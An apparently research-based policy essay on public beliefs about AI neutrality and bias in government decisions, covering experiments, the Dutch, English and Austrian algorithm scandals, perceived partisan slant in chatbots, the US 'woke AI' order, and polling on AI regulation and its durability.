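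Legal scholars had worried that judges would escape blame by following an algorithm and get more by ignoring it. Ozer and colleagues found that participants blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when the judge decided alone. The increase was about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation and 6% when the judge rejected its advice to jail the defendant. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Advice from a probation officer did not have a significantly different effect from the algorithm's, and none of these variations affected whether participants would vote for the judge.

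In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither effect was significant, so the algorithm probably made little difference to how much blame people assigned. Some participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to use their own judgement, and they blamed the judge more.

Of the measures in these experiments, general trust in algorithms is the closest to perceived objectivity. In the first experiment, people who trusted algorithms more blamed the judge somewhat less for following one, though the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. If believers felt betrayed, we would expect them to blame the judge more. But the experiment tested reactions to a wrong prediction rather than to bias, and it measured blame for the judge rather than for the software. To test whether believers feel betrayed by bias, researchers would need to measure people's belief in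 AI's neutrality, show them that a system is biased and see whether believers change their minds more than doubters, which none of these experiments did.

Officials may nevertheless act as if software protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. If the survey results hold outside the survey, the judges are mistaken. Voters would still hold a person responsible, which would be good for accountability, but this wouldn't help defendants if the judges never found out.

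Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario covers only a defendant whom the judge should not have released. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can prove the mistake, so voters have no tragic story to react to. Yet COMPAS became controversial largely because of harmless defendants it had labelled high risk. We may therefore learn little about blame for that kind of bias from evidence about blame for a drunk-driving death.

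### One failure counts against other systems

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake, even if they had watched the algorithm outperform the human. This suggests that support may fall more sharply when an algorithm is at fault than when a person is. The law review article *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists this "asymmetrical forgiveness" among several reasons why people avoid algorithms.

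*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), a study of financial and romantic decisions with 841 participants, notes that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. But that dispute is mainly about people's initial attitudes, and doesn't contradict the finding that they are less forgiving of algorithms after a mistake.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied whether one government system's failure affects people's opinions of other systems. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, they used shortened news reports of real failures and varied whether the reports attributed the failure to an algorithm or a person. One report described a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make calculation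 errors. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The pattern was the same in a nationally representative sample who read about Britain's Universal Credit, and among people with a background in technology who read about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan. Participants thought algorithms were much more alike than people are, which seems to explain the result. When the researchers told participants that states use different contractors and that the algorithms have little in common, they expected an algorithm to fail about as often as a person would. Participants' scores on a quiz about AI made no difference.

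These suspicions could keep people from claiming benefits even if the rules don't change. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for disability benefits or family assistance if their own state used an algorithm. For family assistance, the researchers surveyed only parents and pregnant women, and the gap was about one point on a seven-point scale.

Human oversight removed the effect. In a further experiment, 304 participants read that Michigan had got most of its disability benefit calculations wrong. Some read that a person had made the mistakes, and the rest that an algorithm had. They then predicted how likely Ohio's decisions on these benefits were to be wrong:

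| Who would decide in Ohio | Expected likelihood of mistakes (1–7) |
|---|---|
| An algorithm alone | 5.39 |
| A person, after a failure by a person in Michigan | 4.60 |
| A person, with an algorithm's initial calculation | 4.30 |

This suggests that a government could limit the damage from a scandal by showing that an official makes the final decision in its other systems. But participants only read that a person would decide. They presumably assumed this person would catch the mistakes, which the Dutch student-grant staff failed to do. A second scandal in which officials had simply approved the software's output might make human oversight much less reassuring.

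These stories involved wrong calculations and false accusations, not discrimination, but they suggest how both predictions could be right. A person can accept that a hiring tool isn't prejudiced against women, feel less angry at it than at a sexist recruiter, and still want the company to switch it off because it doesn't work. She may then suspect every other hiring tool too. On this account, belief in AI's neutrality would soften the moral reaction to bias but do little to protect the system's reputation for competence, which mattered more than neutrality in several of the earlier experiments.

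People can also agree that a system is unacceptable but disagree about the remedy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a study of 1,193 people, found that discriminatory algorithms were unpopular across the political spectrum, but people were divided over algorithms designed to favour marginalised groups, partly because they disagreed about who, if anyone, is marginalised. A government that responds to a scandal by adjusting scores in favour of the group the algorithm harmed may therefore lose the support of some people who were angry about the original bias.

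### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much in childcare allowances. It used a risk model to pick out applications for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that it was unlawful and discriminatory for the model to use whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk.

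Officials, not the model, decided how much parents had to repay. They often demanded the whole allowance back because of a small error, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay a small share of the costs. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019, so appeals were of little use to many families. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

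Harsh repayment demands and the lack of an effective remedy probably did most to bring down the government. Ethnic profiling was already part of the scandal, but Amnesty International's detailed account of the risk model appeared nine months after the government resigned. There would still have been a scandal if officials had picked the same families by hand and demanded the same sums.

### England's exam grades

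In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced them with a model that used teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. When results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers had recommended. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade because of how earlier pupils had done. The model relied more on teachers' grades in very small classes, which are more common in private schools.

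Ofqual said its analysis had found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. That didn't calm the protests, which suggests that pupils had a different complaint. Many thought it unfair for a school's history to determine an individual's grade, even if the model applied the rule equally to everyone. This resembles the most common objection to parole scores, that every case is different. Ofqual made matters worse by publishing guidance on using mock exam results in appeals and withdrawing it the same day.

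On 17 August the government backed down and let pupils have their teachers' grades. It could do so within four days because schools had already submitted them. Such a fallback may matter to the public. When Wuttke and colleagues warned people that government could become dependent on AI, the share who felt the country was losing control rose from 45% to 82%.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm". Within two weeks of the reversal, the head of Ofqual had resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant had been told to go. As in the judge experiment, people held officials responsible, but the education secretary kept his job for another year.

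### Austria's job-seeker scores

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort unemployed people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. The middle group would get most of the expensive support, such as training. In a published version of the model, being a woman lowered the score, and care duties lowered it further, but only for women. The head of the AMS replied that the model reflected discrimination in the labour market and didn't create it, and counsellors could have changed a person's group.

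In the Austrian case, the main public complaint was bias, which researchers and digital-rights campaigners raised before the system went into nationwide use. The case then became a legal dispute, and no minister lost office over it. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020, and Austria's highest administrative court set that ruling aside in December 2023.

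### What drove the backlash, and did it last?

The three cases had different mixtures of causes. The assessments below are a judgement based on the events, not on polling.

| Possible cause | Netherlands | England | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Important, because of nationality | Disputed, mostly about schools | The main complaint |
| Error | Important: false suspicions of fraud | Important: grades that pupils hadn't earned | Minor |
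| Harshness | Probably decisive | Important: lost university places | Limited, since the rollout had not begun |
| Lack of appeal | Probably decisive | Important | Minor |

Of the three cases, the one with the clearest bias in the software's own formula produced the smallest public backlash, and the one with the worst consequences produced the largest. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and scale is an obvious alternative explanation. But the pattern is consistent with the experiments in which bias alone provokes a milder reaction when software is responsible. The cases also suggest that a government can't rely on a clean bias audit to prevent a scandal, because Ofqual's reassurance failed within days.

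Little polling exists that could show whether opinion changed permanently. Shortly after the exam reversal, a British survey for BCS, a professional body for computing, found that 53% of adults had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms to make judgements about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to do so. But without the same question from before August, we can't tell how much of this distrust the exams caused. British concern about AI in welfare assessment rose between 2022/23 and 2024, but that is too long after the exams to attribute the rise to them with any confidence.

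In the Netherlands, trust in the House of Representatives fell from about half of adults in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022, according to the national statistics office. The first figure came early in the pandemic, when trust in many institutions was unusually high, and a record-long coalition negotiation followed the childcare benefits scandal. The survey also measured trust in parliament, not in algorithms. Voters made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest again in March 2021, two months after his government resigned over the scandal.

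Changes in official practice are easier to document than changes in public opinion. The Dutch government launched a public register of algorithms in 2022, and English ministers chose teachers' grades over an algorithm when they cancelled exams again in 2021. Ozer and colleagues report that, under public scrutiny, some US jurisdictions have dropped or decided against contracts for COMPAS and the policing tool PredPol. These decisions show that officials expected the public to care, but not that most people had changed their minds about AI.

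## Has AI neutrality become a party issue?

American politicians in both parties accuse AI of bias, but Democrats more often complain that it discriminates by race or sex, and Republicans that chatbots lean left. The Republican complaint became federal policy in July 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI models that are politically neutral. Voters are much less divided. Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation of AI, and the gap between them doesn't seem to have widened during 2026. Any link between beliefs about AI's political slant and support for regulation is mostly an inference, because researchers and pollsters have rarely asked about both.

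### Two kinds of bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives examples of complaints about AI bias from the left and the right. The Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that human bias "gets automated" if nobody addresses it. Trump often calls AI "woke", meaning socially progressive, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has blamed "woke" training data for a left-wing bias.

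Complaints about racial bias and complaints about political bias usually concern different systems. A parole score can be harsher on Black prisoners without expressing any political opinion, and a chatbot can give every user the same progressive answer about taxes. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is partisan could therefore still trust a benefits office's fraud score. But both beliefs make AI seem less objective, since favouring a party is also a form of bias. Some of the Americans who told YouGov that they didn't trust AI to make unbiased decisions may have been thinking of racism, and others of left-wing chatbots.

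Views on whether AI discriminates differ by race, as they did in the polling on parole scores, while views on its political slant differ by party, though less than one might expect.

An attempt to correct racial bias can look like political bias. Google's Gemini once produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and senators from the 1800s, which conservatives took as evidence of a "woke" agenda. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias when it trained the model.

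### How Democrats and Republicans rate chatbots' answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the anonymised answers and judge their slant. Democrats and Republicans both judged nearly all the models to be significantly biased towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

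Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, with a perceived slant about four times as large for OpenAI's. They rated the models from Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning.

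Simple partisanship can't explain this. If people just assumed that AI favoured the other side, Democrats would have said that the models leaned right.

When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said it should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides. People found such answers less biased and trusted them more, so a short instruction can change how neutral an AI seems without changing the model.

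These ratings measure perceived political slant, not accuracy. Hall acknowledges that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one can seem biased. The researchers also did not ask whether people wanted rules for AI or would trust it with a benefits claim.

Newer tests of the models suggest that the perception has some basis. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test modelled on the same research. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, xAI's chatbot, still used left-leaning arguments more often on average. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that Grok had moved to the right on one but counted as an "establishment liberal" on the other. An official trying to certify a chatbot as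 neutral would get a different answer depending on the quiz.

Slant can also vary from user to user. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is tiny and the analysis is preliminary, but a test on a fresh account would miss it, and users may not notice a slant that matches their own views.

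### What happens when people hear that ChatGPT is against their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether perceived political bias changes how people respond to AI. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a short conversation with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

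Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read nothing. Another read that AI systems may be biased, but not in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the side opposed to their own party, so Democrats read about a right-wing skew and Republicans about a left-wing one. The last group also read about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

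People rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. Without a warning, agreement fell by 1.20 points on average after the conversation. With the strongest warning, it fell by only 0.86 points. The warning therefore removed 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The margin of error runs from 16% to 40%. The milder partisan warning removed 23%. The strong warning left people 0.22 standard deviations more attached to the mistaken belief than people who had read nothing. It also reduced the share who completely abandoned the belief from 34% to 22%.

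The general warning about bias made no significant difference. People discounted ChatGPT only when they read that it was biased against their side. This suggests that a notice saying "AI may be biased" would have little effect on public opinion, while a politician's claim that AI favors the other party could have more. Participants who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which fits motivated reasoning.

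Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After a partisan warning, the difference was no longer significant, and the warning's effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between the parties. Democrats therefore seem just as open as Republicans to the claim that ChatGPT is politically biased when the claim concerns their own party.

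The experiment directly tested how perceived political bias affects support for one government use of AI, though it did not measure support for regulation. The strong warning lowered support for politicians' use of AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations, but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. Participants came from an online panel. They answered within minutes of the warning, so the effect may not last.

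### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It requires AI models themselves to be neutral, whereas rules about human oversight or appeals govern how an office uses them. Federal agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

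The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can therefore comply partly through disclosure, for example by publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot. Contracts must require a vendor to pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem.

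The order covers language models bought by federal agencies. It doesn't apply to a state court that uses a scoring formula such as COMPAS. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, but the order doesn't require testing whether a system's decisions affect racial groups differently. A model could pass as politically neutral and still help a benefits office make discriminatory decisions.

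The White House's budget office (OMB) then told agencies how to apply the principles. Its December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of a vendor's own bias tests. The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures, and it expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

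The wording has since softened in one part of government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, proposed a standard contract clause, and Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time.

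By contrast, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo dated 20 October that requires compliance with the White House's directives and supplies template contract language to enforce the principles. Contract terms under the same order now differ noticeably between parts of government.

### Arguments for and against the order

Supporters of Trump's executive order against "woke" AI argue that the government shouldn't spend public money on ideology. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump says that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order's rationale is that people will increasingly rely on AI to learn and find information, so a hidden agenda could mislead them on a large scale. One of its examples is a model that celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to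 do so for white people, which is unequal treatment by race as well as political slant. Supporters can also point out that Democrats in Westwood and colleagues' study saw a left-wing slant in AI models. The order is fairly restrained, since it leaves the private market alone and directs officials to give vendors latitude in how they comply. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also supports a practical argument. If people learn less from a chatbot they think is against them, a government that wants everyone to benefit from AI has a reason to buy models that both parties trust.

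Critics reply that the government can't define neutrality without taking a side. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to, so a model that explains evidence of discrimination could violate it. A separate Brookings commentary calls this approach the inverse of President Joe Biden's, which treated discrimination by AI as the danger. Hall, whose research supports the claim of left-wing slant, writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says she wants the government to test for bias but worries that GSA's clause could let officials call any content they dislike "ideological". Hickok (2026) objects instead that the rule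 is too weak, because OMB's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts.

Much of the disagreement is about whether neutrality can be measured. One way to measure it, the Stanford method, is to ask people from both parties. This would have caught the one-sided answer about the death penalty, but it would also penalise a true statement that both parties dislike. Phillips-Brown's argument that neutrality is impossible for most important systems applies here too, because someone must decide which views deserve equal space.

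The closest polling concerns Trump's AI policy as a whole. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 19% approved of his handling of it and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure, although 77% approved of his performance as president. Republican voters therefore don't seem to have adopted his AI policy as a cause of their own. These figures are only weak evidence about the order, because a voter could approve of it and dislike the rest of the policy.

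### Has support for regulation split by party?

In early 2023, Margalit and Raviv found no gap between Democrats and Republicans in their views on using AI in public policy. In April 2025, a national poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* found similar levels of apprehension about AI in both parties.

By early 2026, Democrats and Republicans clearly differed on at least one question, whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought it had. The closest comparison from the midterm campaign is *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), which reports an October survey of 2,980 people. The figures there were 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

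The gap was 24 points in the first survey and 18 in the second. The two polls used different samples and slightly different wording, so the narrowing may not be real. But Republicans were 15 points more likely to want more regulation in the second poll, the opposite of what we'd expect if they were turning against it.

The gap also depends on the question. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, asked a national sample about specific proposals for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. One aim of the proposals was to make sure these programs "do not have unintended biases". In May, Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported how many voters thought protecting the public interest should come first.

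| Poll in 2026 | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February | New AI must pass a government test before making important decisions | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February | The government may audit such AI already in use | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
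| Fox News, May | Protecting the public interest should take priority | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety should take priority over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |

Both large gaps are on the question of whether the government has done enough. The parties nearly agree when pollsters ask about a rule or a priority instead. The president is a Republican, so some Republicans may hear the question about the government as a criticism of him, and some Democrats may use it to criticize him. This is an interpretation, but it fits the partisan split over Trump's handling of AI.

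The support for audits may not reflect the views of most voters, who know less about the proposals than the respondents did. The Program for Public Consultation briefs people on each proposal before asking for their opinion. The phrase "unintended biases" is also vague enough for a Democrat to picture a hiring tool that rejects Black applicants and a Republican to picture one that penalises conservatives. They could both support an audit and then disagree about what the auditor should look for. To find out whether they do, a survey would have to specify the kind of bias.

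Margalit and Raviv studied support for using AI, not for regulating it, so their result isn't a strict baseline for any of these polls. Comparing 2023 with 2026 therefore can't show that polarisation began in between. The only two questions that nearly match were asked eight months apart, which is too short to reveal much about a long-term trend.

The parties do differ over foreign competition. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a September Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over countries such as China. But mentioning China doesn't necessarily turn Republicans against regulation. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked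 voters whether limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead, and 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said it was.

Voters also disagree about which party handles AI better. In April, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans (Fox News, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in September gave the Republicans a small advantage. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, while 29% saw no difference or had no opinion. In the same poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI.

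AI regulation already divides the parties, though less than the most partisan issues do. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done better than him on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, and AI also had the largest share of respondents (24%) who thought the two would have done about the same. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach could benefit. Competing for that benefit could make AI more partisan, because a party gains little from a position its opponents share.

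## Which AI rules are likely to last if public beliefs shift?

Public support has done little to protect AI rules so far. Since 2021, legislators have loosened several American bans on police facial recognition, repealed Colorado's duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination, postponed the main duties in the EU's AI Act and relaxed Britain's limits on automated decisions. Voters may have changed their minds about facial recognition, but probably because of crime rather than a belief that the software is neutral. The right to have a human reconsider a decision has lasted best and is one of the most popular rules, although there is only weak evidence that human reviewers correct biased software.

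Policy durability is a rule's ability to survive changes in public opinion, government or events without legislators repealing it or officials weakening it in practice. Nobody has tracked support for a particular rule while beliefs about AI's neutrality changed, so any forecast of which rules will last is an inference. Past cases can test such forecasts only roughly, partly because rules that legislators leave alone rarely make the news.

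### The belief behind each rule

The table below lists the belief that seems to underlie support for each rule and the kind of event most likely to weaken that support. The entries are judgements based on the surveys and experiments already described.

| Rule | Belief its support mainly rests on | Event that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Free deployment | AI is more accurate or less biased than officials | A scandal over errors or discrimination |
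| Human oversight | Officials notice and correct the software's mistakes | Proof that officials simply approved its output |
| Right to a human decision | A person can understand a case in ways software can't | Long queues, or reviewers who almost never change anything |
| Bias audit | Bias is possible, and a test can find it | A scandal involving a system that had passed, or a belief that auditors are partisan |
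| Ban | No safeguard would make this use acceptable | A rise in crime or costs, or a convincing safeguard |
| Neutrality requirement | AI leans against one's own side, and the government can judge neutrality fairly | A change of government |

Belief in AI's neutrality matters most for support for free deployment and for bans. People have less reason to let software decide alone if they stop believing it is impartial, and less reason to ban it if they stop expecting it to discriminate. In the German facial-recognition survey, perceived discrimination was linked much more strongly to support for a ban than to support for independent testing. If that link were causal, a fall in perceived discrimination would reduce support for a ban about three times as much as support for testing.

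The right to a human decision should be much less vulnerable to shifts in belief about AI's objectivity, because people want it for reasons that have little to do with bias. In the Johns Hopkins poll, even people who like AI supported it. Bad experiences with human review could still weaken that support. A claimant who waits four months for a reviewer to confirm the original refusal may conclude that the right is worthless, whatever she thinks of the software.

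Neutrality requirements have a different weakness, since both parties can want neutral AI but mean different things by it. A later president could also revoke President Trump's order against "woke AI" without Congress's approval.

### Proposition 25 in California

In 2020, Californians held a rare direct vote on government use of algorithms. Proposition 25 was a referendum on a 2018 state law that would have replaced cash bail, in which defendants pay to leave jail before trial, with risk-assessment tools. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% voted against the proposition.

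Proposition 25, the package that California voters rejected, included human oversight. According to KQED's *Californians Vote No on Replacing Cash Bail, Reject Proposition 25*, its risk assessment tools would have advised judges, who would have made the final decision. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone free automatically, while people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail with no option for release.

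Doubts about the neutrality of risk scores were prominent in the campaign over California's proposition to end cash bail. Mother Jones' *California Votes to Keep Cash Bail* lists the ACLU of Southern California, Human Rights Watch and the state conference of the NAACP among the progressive groups that campaigned against the measure. Progressives generally agreed that cash bail was unfair to poor defendants and people of colour, but disagreed about whether risk scores would be even more racist. JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) explains that the Advancement Project, a civil rights group, supported the measure because it thought the law would free people who were in jail only because they couldn't afford bail.

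But voters had other reasons to reject Proposition 25. Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) describes opposition from a bail industry fighting for its survival, law enforcement groups, and a smaller number of civil rights advocates. Some progressives feared that judges would jail more people. Other voters might have liked cash bail, or felt that keeping the existing system was safer than adopting a complicated proposal.

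Money alone probably doesn't explain the result. The bail industry spent $10 million to defeat the measure, but the measure's supporters raised $13.6 million. The industry probably mattered most by gathering the signatures that put the law on hold and the question on the ballot. A general wish for harsher justice doesn't explain the result well either. On the same day, KQED reports, Californians rejected Proposition 20, which would have made it easier to jail people for some thefts.

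The vote is therefore consistent with the idea that doubts about bias reduced support for using algorithms, but it can't show how many voters had those doubts, because people could have voted no whether they thought the scores were fair or racist.

Voters refused to require risk scores across the state, but they did not vote to remove them from counties that already used them. EFF, the digital-rights group, cites a December 2019 report that 49 of California's 58 counties used the tools in their bail systems. Algorithms adopted county by county, without a public vote, may be hard to remove because few people know about them. Few Britons, for example, had heard of AI in welfare assessment when the Ada Lovelace Institute asked.

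### Loosened bans on facial recognition

San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and other American cities and some states soon passed similar bans. Several places later loosened theirs. Vermont, which had prohibited police use in 2020, allowed it the next year for investigating the sexual exploitation of children. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a sharp rise in homicides, its council voted to let police request searches in violent-crime cases.

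Virginia's change to its facial recognition rules is the most informative. A 2021 law in effect stopped local police from using the technology until the legislature approved it. A 2022 law then allowed it for a list of purposes, as long as the software had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and performed about equally well across demographic groups. Republicans won the governorship and the lower house between the two laws, but a Democratic senator sponsored the second, so the change of government can't fully explain the shift.

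Virginia legislators replaced a ban with something close to an audit. This matches the prediction in the table, since a convincing safeguard removes the main argument for prohibition. It also fits the American survey in which majorities thought facial recognition would probably help police solve crimes, even though few Black adults expected it to make policing fairer. None of this shows that people in Virginia or New Orleans had become more confident that the software was neutral. They may have been just as doubtful but more worried about crime.

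A ban can lose support when voters are offered safeguards instead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the safeguards.

The same voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, and over no regulation by 78% to 8%. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

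The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the poll's wording favoured its position. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. Support for oversight also varied from 59% to 78% depending on the question. The sponsor's interest matters less for the data-centre result, because the wording of the ban stayed the same and only the alternative changed. Applying that result to police facial recognition is still an inference, because the question was about data centres.

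Loosening a ban can also lead to further weakening. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had for about two years received live facial-recognition alerts from a private camera network, which the 2022 rules did not seem to permit. The limits remained law while officers worked around them, and a poll on support for the limits would not have shown this.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

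Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it ever took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what disappeared:

- the duty on developers and users of AI to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination
- the requirement for companies that use AI to run risk-management programmes
- the requirement for them to assess the system's impact
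- reporting to the state's attorney general

The new law still gives people rights when a decision goes against them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires an organisation whose system contributes to refusing someone a job, a loan or a public benefit to describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and request "meaningful human review". The Senate passed the law by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

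Public opinion doesn't seem to have driven Colorado's change to its AI law. In a national poll by the Program for Public Consultation in February 2026, large majorities of both parties said the government should be able to audit AI that already makes important decisions. Three months later, Colorado's legislators removed the part of their law closest to an audit, a weaker requirement that companies assess their own systems. Coloradans may differ from the country as a whole, but probably not by that much.

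Colorado replaced its 2024 law without a change of government. Governor Jared Polis signed both laws, though he had expressed reservations about the first, and Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader of the Senate, sponsored both. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez calls the original "pretty aggressive". The sponsors were still worried about bias. At the signing of the new law, Senate President James Coleman said he had once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again as James and got the job.

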